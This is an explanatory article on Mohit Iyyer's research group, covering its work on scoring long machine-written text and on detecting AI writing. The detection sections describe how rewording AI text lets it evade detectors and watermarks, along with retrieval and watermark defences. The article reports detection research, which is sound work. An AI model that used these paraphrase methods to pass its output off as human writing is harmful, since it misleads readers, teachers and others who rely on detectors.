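# Mohit Iyyer's research group and its influence on evaluating long-form text and detecting AI writing

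## Iyyer's research group and the two problems it studies

Mohit Iyyer is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the study of programs that read and write human language. He is an associate professor at the University of Maryland, College Park, and his staff profile there, *Mohit Iyyer*, lists him as faculty director of the university's master's programme in artificial intelligence. Since 2021, much of his group's work has concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and long-form generation, in which a machine writes a paragraph or more, such as a summary, an explanatory answer, a report or a story. The group studies how to judge whether such text is good and how to tell that a machine wrote it.

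Iyyer received his PhD from the University of Maryland in 2017, spent a year at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and joined the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2018, according to his CV. His interest in long text began with fiction. In Maryland's *Mohit Iyyer Joins Computer Science Faculty as an Associate Professor*, he recalled being fascinated by "whether, and if so, how, a computer can write an engaging story". He returned to Maryland in January 2025. Five graduate students came with him, according to *Former CLIP Graduate Student Returns as Faculty Member* (2025), a news story from UMIACS, a Maryland research institute. The group's papers up to 2024 therefore list Massachusetts as the affiliation and most later ones list Maryland, though many of the same people wrote them.

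Kalpesh Krishna, who finished a PhD with Iyyer in 2023, worked on both problems. That year, Krishna was first author of LongEval, a set of guidelines for people who judge summaries, and of a study in which paraphrasing defeated AI-text detectors. Krishna also shared lead authorship of FActScore, which scores a text's factual claims one at a time. Both Iyyer and Krishna had studied paraphrasing before. Iyyer co-wrote a 2018 paper on paraphrases that fool language-processing programs, and Krishna led a 2020 paper on paraphrasing as a way to change a text's style. Krishna is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind and was a core contributor to Google's early Gemini models.

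Marzena Karpinska was a postdoctoral researcher in the group from 2021 to 2024 and worked on many of its experiments with human readers. Karpinska then became a senior researcher at Microsoft and is now an assistant professor at Simon Fraser University. The university's natural language group announced the appointment in April 2026. Yixiao Song, whom Iyyer advised jointly with the linguist Rajesh Bhatt, finished a PhD in 2025 on measuring factual accuracy. Song is now a research scientist at Google, according to Iyyer's list of former members.

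Yapei Chang began working with Iyyer in 2020 as an undergraduate at Smith College and started a PhD in 2022. Chang led BooookScore, a measure of coherence in summaries of whole books, and PostMark, a method for hiding a recognisable signal in a model's output. Jenna Russell began a PhD at Massachusetts in September 2024 and moved to Maryland four months later, according to Russell's website. Russell leads the group's recent work on who can recognise AI writing and how much of it newspapers print. Chang and Russell are both still Iyyer's students.

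Katherine Thai completed her PhD under Iyyer in December 2025 with work on how well language models analyse literature. She is now the founding AI research scientist at Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector of the same name, according to Pangram's *Katherine Thai*. Her job links the group to a company whose detector the group uses in its audits of published writing.

### Judging a long text

A program can mark the answer to "What is the capital of France?" because only one answer is right, but two historians asked why the Roman Republic fell may write good answers that differ in both wording and main points. Malaviya, Iyyer and colleagues (2025) observed in *Contextualized Evaluations* that a good explanation of how antibiotics work also depends on how much the person asking already knows. When they gave evaluators an artificial context for each question, the evaluators relied less on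 surface matters such as style, and the ranking of some pairs of models reversed.

The older automatic scores avoid all this by counting words. BLEU, designed for translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, compare a machine's text with a reference written by a person and count the words and short word sequences they share. Suppose the reference is "The bridge closed in March because inspectors found cracks." The machine sentence "Inspectors discovered cracks, so the crossing shut in March" has the facts right, but only five of its nine words and one of its eight two-word sequences appear in the reference. "The bridge closed in May because inspectors found cracks" has the date wrong but matches on eight words and six sequences, so it scores much higher. Over several paragraphs the number of acceptable wordings grows, so a match with any single reference means even less.

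Song's thesis, which UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense* summarises, tested such scores on explanatory answers in seven subjects, including history, economics and biology. Song and colleagues recruited specialists to judge the answers and compared their verdicts with the automatic scores. Some scores did well on a single quality such as coherence, but none consistently matched human judgement of the whole answer. However, Chang later led a project, BLEUBERI, in which the word-matching score BLEU worked well as a reward signal for training models to follow instructions, according to Chang's website. The two results are compatible because a crude signal can improve a model over many thousands of training examples and still be a poor guide to the quality of a single answer.

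Human readers are the obvious alternative, but they are slow, and someone who checks a summary of a novel has to know the novel. The choice of reader also matters. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked English teachers and paid crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate stories. Unlike the teachers, the crowd workers failed to distinguish machine-written stories from human ones. Their judgements improved when they saw a machine's story beside a human one, which gave them a basis for comparison. In Song's comparison, specialists also reliably caught factual errors that crowd workers missed, and the crowd workers tended to reward superficial qualities such as conciseness.

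Researchers have responded by asking narrower questions than "Is this good?" One is whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source document supports everything in the summary. If a medical report describes a trial with 40 patients and the summary gives 400, the summary is unfaithful. A faithful summary can still be false if the source is mistaken.

Evaluators can check a long text by splitting it into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two, that Curie was born in Warsaw and that she won two Nobel Prizes. A checker can then look up each claim and calculate the text's factual precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. A biography with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a factual precision of 80%. Factual precision doesn't account for omissions,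 so a model can raise its score by writing less and including only facts it is likely to get right.

Whether people do the splitting or the checking, someone has to measure how far they agree. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which different people's judgements of the same text match: if two readers give the same label to 80 of 100 sentences, their raw agreement is 80%. That can flatter them badly. Suppose each reader marks 90 of the 100 sentences as supported and 10 as unsupported, and the two never pick the same unsupported sentence. They still agree on 80 sentences, though they have not found a single error in common. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *p*ₑ:

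κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11, so the readers agreed slightly less often than if they had labelled sentences at random in the same proportions. Errors are rare in most good summaries, so chance agreement is usually high in faithfulness studies, and a high raw percentage of agreement deserves some suspicion.

### Telling whether a machine wrote it

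A detector is a program that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. The classic designs look for different things.

A watermark check looks for a statistical signal that the model's provider hid in the text. In a common scheme, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before the model generates each token (a word or piece of a word), and the provider makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. The check therefore very rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, but it works only if the provider added a watermark,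 and rewording the text replaces the tokens that carry the signal.

Statistical outlier tests need no help from the provider. They measure how predictable a text is by averaging the probabilities a language model assigns to each successive word into a single score, usually perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Machine text tends to score low because models mostly generate probable words. Some human text also scores low, especially plain or formulaic prose, and an unusual prompt can make machine text score high. Binoculars, a detector from another Maryland group and the subject of the University of Maryland's *UMD CS Graduate Student Abhimanyu Hans Leads Team Behind New AI Text Detection Tool*, uses two models to correct for this. It compares the text's perplexity under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions for the same passage are under the first.

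Developers build a trained classifier by collecting many human and machine texts, labeling them, and adjusting a neural network until it separates the two. The network then measures how closely a text resembles its training examples, so it may do worse on a genre or an AI model missing from those examples. Pangram is a trained classifier, as are the open-source detectors built on RoBERTa, an older language model.

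Each of these methods gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the text counts as AI-written. That threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of AI-written texts correctly labeled, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts wrongly labeled as AI-written. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose a school has 1,000 essays that students wrote and 100 that a chatbot wrote. Detector A has a higher advertised detection rate than detector B, 95% versus 80%, but that rate depends on a loose threshold that also flags 10% of human essays, while B's stricter threshold flags 1%. The table gives these hypothetical results, along with A's results after the school tightens its threshold to match B's.

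| Detector and threshold | Human essays wrongly flagged (of 1,000) | AI essays caught (of 100) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, loose | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| A, strict | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| B, strict | 10 | 80 | 89% |

At the loose setting, A wrongly flags 100 students, more than half of all those it flags. At the same false positive rate as B, A catches 20 fewer AI essays. Only the comparison at a shared rate shows which detector better separates human from AI writing at the setting the school would use. Summary figures that average over all thresholds can hide this difference because they include performance at settings no school could tolerate.

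The shared false positive rate has to be low because accusing a student who did the work does more harm than missing an essay written by AI. In the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, Maryland computer scientist Soheil Feizi says false positives worry him most in education, where he thinks they are more likely for students whose second language is English. Professional writers face such accusations too. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who says she wrote a sample herself and then heard from a prospective client that several detectors had flagged it.

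The acceptable false positive rate is a policy choice. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, proposed that an institution set a cap on the errors it will accept, then compare detectors under that cap. Their strict cap was a false positive rate of 0.5%, or five of the school's 1,000 essays. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram met it while still catching AI text reliably. Open-source detectors mislabelled up to 78% of human text, which would mean as many as 780 of the 1,000 essays, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on the study.

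Rates this low are also hard to measure. If a detector wrongly flags five of 1,000 human essays, its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Even if it flags none of them, the true rate could still be 0.3%, and a university that checks 100,000 essays a year would then wrongly accuse about 300 students. Supporting a claim of "near zero" requires testing the detector on a very large sample of human writing that resembles the writing it will be used to check.

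### What joins the two problems

Both problems depend on knowing which readers, scores and thresholds to trust. An automatic factuality score is useful only if it agrees with careful readers, but careful readers are hard to identify because there is no record of how good a story or an explanation truly is. Agreement between readers is limited evidence, because people can make the same mistake. Detection is easier to check, because an experimenter who collects the texts knows who wrote each one and can mark the readers' answers right or wrong.

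Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, used that advantage to find out which people are good judges. They had annotators label 300 articles and explain each decision, and found that people who often write with language models recognised AI text very well without any training. Besides telltale vocabulary, the annotators cited originality and clarity, which evaluators of long text also try to score. Iyyer told UMIACS that the group is studying whether a model that writes more creatively also becomes harder to detect. To answer that, the researchers will need a measure of creativity that readers can agree on and a detector whose errors they know.

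## Studies of how to judge long machine-written text

Two 2021 papers from Iyyer's group found serious faults in how researchers evaluated long-form generation, one in the use of an automatic score and the other in the use of paid readers. The group's later methods break a long text into small pieces and judge each one separately, which makes scores more consistent but introduces new problems.

### Two critiques from 2021

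Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, began by building a system to answer questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system searched Wikipedia for relevant passages and then wrote a paragraph with those passages as input. It took first place on a public leaderboard that scored answers with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words two texts share in the same order.

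The leading system made almost no use of the passages it retrieved. When the researchers replaced them with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, its ROUGE-L score hardly changed, falling from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers who compared the two sets of answers preferred the originals 40% of the time and the random-passage answers 33% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

Repeated questions were part of the reason. For each of 300 questions from the validation set, which developers hold back from training to check their systems, the researchers found the seven most similar training questions and asked crowd workers to compare them. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so a system could score well by reproducing answers it had seen. Agreement among the workers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.29, though the researchers also checked the labels by hand.

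The score was also easy to inflate. Copying the question five times earned a ROUGE-L of 16.9 on the test set, while RAG, a published system that searched for evidence and wrote real answers, earned 14.1. On the validation set, Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored only 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Most of the volunteers were computer science graduate students, though, who told the researchers that they often didn't know enough about the topic to say whether an answer was correct.

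Karpinska and colleagues quantified the weakness of human ratings by comparing crowd workers with English teachers. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit story-writing forum and paired each with a human story and one from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, both cut to at most 150 words. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The table gives average scores for coherence and relevance. The ranges cover three groups of crowd workers who rated the same human stories on different days.

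| Raters | Stories | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind of story | Human | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both kinds side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.49 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.39 | 2.70 |
| English teachers | Human | 4.38 | 3.82 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.73 | 2.54 |

A researcher who used only the third day's relevance ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did. Many workers also barely read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, whereas the teachers averaged about 70 seconds on the human stories. The teachers cost only a little more, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for the workers.

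Some of the teachers' advantage probably came from practice rather than expertise. The same three teachers rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. Practice also seems to help the frequent ChatGPT users in Russell's detection study. Even the teachers often disagreed, though. When two of them discussed their most disputed ratings, they resolved about 80%, but in about a fifth of cases one of them had already changed their earlier score on a second reading.

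### LongEval: judging a summary clause by clause

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to get annotators to agree more closely on whether long summaries are faithful. They first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. In 73% of them, nobody had evaluated the long summaries by hand (101 papers had no human evaluation, and 17 had it only for short summaries). Of the other 44 papers, 37 had annotators judge the whole summary at once, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

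The researchers compared that usual practice with a finer one. They split each summary at conjunctions and punctuation into units that were often clauses, and asked annotators whether the source supported each one. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a summary of *n* clauses gets the average of its judgements:

*F* = (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₙ) / *n*

Three annotators judged each of 120 summaries both by rating the whole summary and by judging its clauses. The summaries covered science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset and biomedical articles from PubMed. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of the annotators' scores for the same SQuALITY summary fell from 18.5 with whole-summary ratings to 6.8 with clause judgements. On PubMed it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. When the researchers stopped the PubMed models from copying long phrases out of the articles, it fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3.

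Annotators can give a summary the same score while marking different clauses as unsupported, so a smaller spread in scores doesn't necessarily mean that they found the same errors. Averaging many small judgements also reduces the spread by cancelling out some individual quirks. Steadier scores still help in comparing models, because fewer summaries are needed to establish a difference. Both methods put the models in the same order.

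Judging every clause is slow, so the researchers tested what would happen if annotators judged a random half. They ranked the summaries using the half set and the full set, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 across the two datasets. At 0.89, about 94% of pairs of summaries stay in the same order. Some of that similarity arises because the half set was drawn from the full set of judgements. Using half the judgements also increased the spread between annotators by 30–40%.

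Krishna and colleagues also tried highlighting the sentences in the source most relevant to each clause. The highlights sped up the first few judgements on a document, but annotators were no more accurate with them (92%, against 93% without) and slightly slower overall. Most still found they had to read the whole source.

LongEval's formula gives every clause equal weight, so in a summary of a drug trial, a wrong dose lowers the score as much as a wrong hospital name. The researchers acknowledged this but argued that importance is hard to define across subjects and depends partly on the reader. FActScore later also weighted facts equally.

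### FActScore and VeriScore: checking claims automatically

LongEval needs a person to compare the summary with its source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a way to check text that has no single source, using biographies and Wikipedia. Sewon Min of the University of Washington led the work with Krishna. The automatic version has four steps:

1. The evaluator asks a model for a biography of a named person and sets aside any reply in which the model declines to answer.
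2. A language model splits the biography into atomic claims.
3. For each claim, a search program finds passages in Wikipedia, and another language model reads them and decides whether the claim is true or false. One version adds a second test, which hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that token is.
4. The evaluator calculates each biography's factual precision and averages the results.

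The researchers first had people check biographies that three AI systems had written about 183 subjects. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects got more obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. The systems tested date from 2022 and early 2023.

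Human checking cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues reported that automatic scoring came within two percentage points of the human score, but only if the evaluator picked the right variant for each model. The variant that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for Perplexity. The error was also measured on the overall score, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out, so a two-point error doesn't mean that 98% of the individual verdicts were right.

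Biographies suit this method because almost everything in them is a checkable fact. Other answers mix facts with advice, opinions and comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer that likens betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. FActScore would extract that comparison as a claim, find nothing in Wikipedia to support it, and count it as an error. A model that used such comparisons would then seem less truthful than one that didn't.

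VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and include the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. The extracting model works through the answer one sentence at a time, also reading up to three sentences before and one after so that it can replace a pronoun such as "his" with the person's name. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives up to ten results to a second model, which labels the claim supported or unsupported. When the researchers checked the extraction on different kinds of text, it found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories.

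Three annotators compared the claims VeriScore extracted with those from SAFE, another 2024 metric, which adapted FActScore's method for other subjects. They preferred VeriScore's claims in 93% of comparisons. The test somewhat favored VeriScore because the researchers saved money by leaving out SAFE's last step, which removes irrelevant claims.

VeriScore also changes how the score is calculated from the claims. Suppose answer A makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and answer B makes four, all supported. Factual precision is 75% for A and 100% for B, although A gives the reader almost four times as many supported facts. Min and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended publishing the number of claims and the share of refusals beside the score. According to ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* (2023), a copy of their software's instructions, the software also lowers the score by default for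 any answer with fewer than ten claims, which would include B.

VeriScore combines precision with recall, which here means how close an answer comes to an expected number of supported claims, *K*. If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *C*, then:

*P* = *S* / *C*, *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1), *F*₁@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The researchers set *K* to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced for that kind of question. The table shows the two answers with two possible values of *K*.

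| Answer | Supported claims | Factual precision | *F*₁@*K* if *K* = 12 | *F*₁@*K* if *K* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 20 | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

B scores far lower when other models write long answers and scores higher when they write short ones, with the order switching between *K* = 5 and *K* = 6 in this example. A VeriScore result therefore depends on which other models the evaluator tested. Song and colleagues noted that it can also penalise short answers to questions that don't need longer ones.

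VeriScore is also slow. A typical answer of 14 sentences contains about 23 claims and needs roughly 60 searches and model calls, which take about 100 seconds. For *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract and check claims together. VeriFastScore runs a search for each sentence of the answer, reads all the results at once, and lists the claims with their labels.

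The researchers reported that VeriFastScore was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall, although the average times they gave, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 seconds for VeriFastScore, imply a factor of about 4.5. VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for whole models. It is much less dependable for identifying particular errors, because it extracted the same claim as VeriScore and gave it the same label only 66% of the time. VeriFastScore was also trained on VeriScore's output, so a high correlation shows that it imitates VeriScore well, including any mistakes they share.

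The slower original is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, used it as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Objections to claim-by-claim scoring

Much of the published criticism concerns splitting text into claims. A program can turn one fact into several claims, each counted separately. From a sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. A model could gain or lose four points on a single statement.

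Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. An answer about rainforests mentioned unpredictable weather that can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms and marked it unsupported, so the model that wrote the answer lost the point because of VeriScore's error. Rajendhran and colleagues found that VeriFastScore, which processes the whole answer at once, handled this sentence correctly but sometimes joined unrelated clauses into a false statement of cause and effect. They also pointed to work outside the group, including a measure of splitting quality by Wanner and colleagues and a catalogue of common splitting errors by Hu and colleagues.

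Some statements can't be split without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker might confirm both the victory and the reputation without finding evidence that one strengthened the other. VeriScore keeps such claims whole, but long claims are harder to confirm from a page of search results.

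VeriScore counts a claim as "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When annotators checked 320 claims for the VeriScore study, they found that the search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. About 94% of the unsupported claims in that sample were therefore ones the evidence hadn't settled. A low score may mean that a model invents things or that it writes about matters Google's short extracts don't cover, so it is risky to read one minus VeriScore's precision as a rate of false statements.

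*Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the equal weights. It divides a reference answer into points worth one, two or three marks and scores a new answer by the share of the marks it earns. An answer that covers three minor points but misses the critical one gets 50%, whereas with equal weights it would get 75%. The weighted score matched quality rankings better than an unweighted checklist did on all ten datasets, but GPT-4o produced those rankings. The checklist was also made without the reference answer, so the improvement may come as much from the reference as from the weights.

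LongEval partly supports giving every clause equal weight, since its clause scores ranked the models in the same order as readers' overall ratings. That result helps someone choosing between models, but not a doctor reading a single summary that gives a wrong dose.

### Whole books and professional reports

Each of these steps is harder for a book, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over hundreds of pages and few annotators have time to read them. In BooookScore, Chang, Kyle Lo, Tanya Goyal and Iyyer avoided the problem by measuring coherence, which a reader can judge from the summary alone. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 recently published books and collected 1,193 annotations of places where the summaries became confusing, for instance because a character appeared without introduction. They identified eight types of error from these annotations. A language model checks new summaries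 for these errors, and the score is the share of sentences that have none.

The researchers used BooookScore to compare two ways of summarising a book too long for a model to read at once. Summarising each part and then merging the summaries gave more coherent results, while updating one running summary kept more detail, which some annotators preferred. A high BooookScore doesn't show that a summary is faithful to the book, because a coherent summary can still describe events that never happen in it.

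Checking faithfulness automatically would require a model that can read a novel and tell whether a statement about it is true. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues tested this ability in 2024 with NoCha. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them, each with one true statement and one slightly different false statement. The model received the whole book, judged the two claims separately, and earned credit only if it got both right, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Models did better when a single sentence in the book was enough to judge the claims than when they had to reason about the story as a whole.

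The pairs guard against a model that tends to call every claim true, which would get half the individual claims right but none of the pairs. The result also meant that models from mid-2024 could not be trusted to check summaries of novels without human help, but it does not establish the limit of current models.

The group's more recent work includes *AnalystBench* (Pham, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 professional report-writing tasks, each with a collection of documents that includes more than plain text. A model may have to process millions of tokens before it writes a report. Pham and colleagues score each report against an expert-validated checklist of what it should contain, and separately test whether its contents are grounded in the documents. An accurate report can therefore lose marks on the checklist if it leaves out an essential finding.

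## Experiments on detecting AI-written text

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether the leading detectors of the day could still identify AI text after a second program reworded it. They used text from three language models and set each detector to a false positive rate of 1%. Rewording let much of the text evade detection. On text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, the detection rate of DetectGPT, a statistical outlier test, fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. A watermark made of green and red tokens held up best, with its detection rate falling from 100% to 57.2%.

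Some detectors did badly even on text that had not been reworded. OpenAI's own classifier detected 30% of the text from GPT-3.5, a newer model, and OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The reworded texts mostly kept their meaning. Three English teachers and editors compared 60 of them with the originals, and more than 80% of their ratings were in the top two of five grades. The sample left out the most heavily reworded texts.

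These results are from early 2023, and trained classifiers have improved a great deal since. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4 caught 95.1% of AI-written essays that the same paraphrasing program had reworded.

### Searching a provider's past outputs

Rewording changes the words of a text but leaves most of its content, so a company can recognise its own model's output if it keeps a copy. The retrieval defence that Krishna and colleagues proposed has four steps:

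1. The provider stores every text its model produces.
2. An encoder turns each stored text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When someone submits a text for checking, the provider encodes it in the same way and compares it with every stored vector. The text's score is its similarity to the closest match.
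4. If the score is above a threshold *T*, which the provider chooses, the service reports the text as AI-written.

If **y**′ is the vector of the submitted text and **y**₁ to **y***ₙ* are the stored vectors, then:

score = max*ᵢ* (**y**′ · **y***ᵢ*) / (|**y**′| |**y***ᵢ*|)

The similarity score is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, so an unaltered copy of a stored text scores 1. Suppose a reworded chatbot essay scores 0.85 against its original, and an essay that a student wrote alone scores 0.60 against the closest stored text. A threshold of 0.75 separates the two. Lowering it to 0.55 would catch texts that had been reworded more heavily, but it would also flag the student's essay.

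The researchers also tried BM25, an older, standard search method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. They scored the best match by how many words the two texts shared. With 9,000 stored texts from three models, this method found 95.2% of the most heavily reworded GPT-2 XL answers, compared with 75.4% for the vectors.

A larger test used two stores of 15 million machine-written passages each. At a false positive rate of 1%, BM25 found 97.3% of reworded texts in the store of book-like passages and 80.4% in the store of Wikipedia-like ones. A bigger store contains more passages that happen to resemble something a person wrote, so the provider has to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 1%, and some reworded texts then score below it. As the stores grew from 1 million passages to 15 million, the detection rate fell by one percentage point for books and by almost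 ten for Wikipedia.

The store of 15 million answers that Krishna and colleagues searched is small for a popular chatbot. They put ChatGPT's traffic in 2023 at about two billion visits a month, so even at one answer per visit, the store held less than 1% of a month's output. They estimated that a month of answers would fit in five terabytes, but only a provider could measure accuracy at that scale. The search also works less well on short passages. It found fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when they were only 20 words long, and its detection rate levelled off at about 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words.

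The defence covers only text that a cooperating provider has stored. A teacher would have to query every company whose chatbot a student might have used, and none of them would hold text from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The checking service also creates a privacy risk, because someone could submit guesses about another user's conversations and see which match. Krishna and colleagues suggested restricting the service to trusted users such as teachers, returning only a yes or no, and limiting the number of queries.

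A match also doesn't establish who wrote the text first. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address or proofreads a student's own essay, a copy goes into the store. The researchers proposed also searching the model's training data, which would show that the speech already existed but not that the student wrote the essay.

### The impossibility argument

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, reached a gloomier conclusion in the same year. The team, which included Soheil Feizi, proved a limit on how well any detector can perform:

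AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of AI and human writing differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

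If TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875, and if TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.68. The detection rate also can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, so a detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

The theorem is sound, but it justifies pessimism about detection only if better models write more like people and so push the total variation distance towards zero. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with artificial data and with GPT-2 models of different sizes, where the larger models had smaller estimated distances. They acknowledged that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate for real text.

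Krishna and colleagues replied that their retrieval defence "directly contradicts" the impossibility result. More accurately, the defence falls outside the result's scope, because the result applies to a detector that has only the text, and the defence also searches the provider's records. Even if a model wrote exactly as people do, a copy of its answer would still match the stored answer, and a person would be very unlikely to write the same few paragraphs independently.

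However, Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated rewording cut retrieval's detection rate from 100% to below 60%. In *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey of the dispute, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) asked whether the search had missed texts that kept their meaning or the rewording had changed the meaning too much for a match. Crowd workers in Sadasivan's study rated about 70% of the reworded passages 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving content, so both explanations remain possible.

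The survey also covers a second reply to the theorem, by Souradip Chakraborty and others, several of whom helped write the survey. They showed that small differences between human and AI writing add up over many samples, so detection remains possible unless the two are identical. In the simplest case, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two, so halving that distance quadruples the number of samples. This helps someone judging an account with hundreds of posts more than a teacher with a single essay.

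### A watermark for third parties

Most watermarks, like retrieval, depend on the provider. *PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that an outsider can add to a finished text. The program converts the text to a vector and uses the vector to select words from a secret table, and a language model then rewrites the text to include those words. Anyone with the table can check a text by repeating the selection and counting how many of the selected words, or close synonyms, appear. Rewording the text changes the vector only slightly, so much the same words are selected again.

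In the main experiments, Chang and colleagues inserted words equal to 12% of the text's length, or 36 words for a 300-word answer. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected at least 96% of watermarked texts before rewording and 46% to 73% afterwards, depending on the model and task. On GPT-4's text, the only competing method that also worked without access to the model's probabilities detected less than 2% after rewording.

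The table shows the results for GPT-4's text when the researchers inserted fewer or more words. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each watermarked text with its original.

| Words inserted, as a share of the text | Watermarked text judged at least as good | Detection rate after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 84% | 20.8% |
| 12% | 64% | 59.4% |
| 20% | 62% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 55% | 98.0% |

PostMark may also make a text less accurate. Chang and colleagues used FActScore to check 100 biographies by a small Llama model, and factual precision fell from 40.2% to 37.3% with 12% insertion and to 38.3% with 6%. Differences this small are uncertain with 100 texts, but two other watermarks lowered the score by similar amounts. PostMark's insertions sometimes add new claims. In one example, it added a sentence praising an air force commander's attention to detail, which the original passage had not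 mentioned.

Two annotators judged most watermarked answers at least as good as the originals. When asked to point out the inserted words, they found about 3% of them.

### Readers who know AI writing

The experiment by Russell and colleagues used 300 articles in five batches of 60, with each batch half human-written and half AI-generated. The human articles were from eight American publications, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle, so readers couldn't use the topic to tell them apart. In two batches the researchers also altered the AI articles to make them harder to recognise. Five people who often used AI tools for writing judged every article. Their majority vote was correct for all 150 human articles and wrong for only one of the 150 AI articles.

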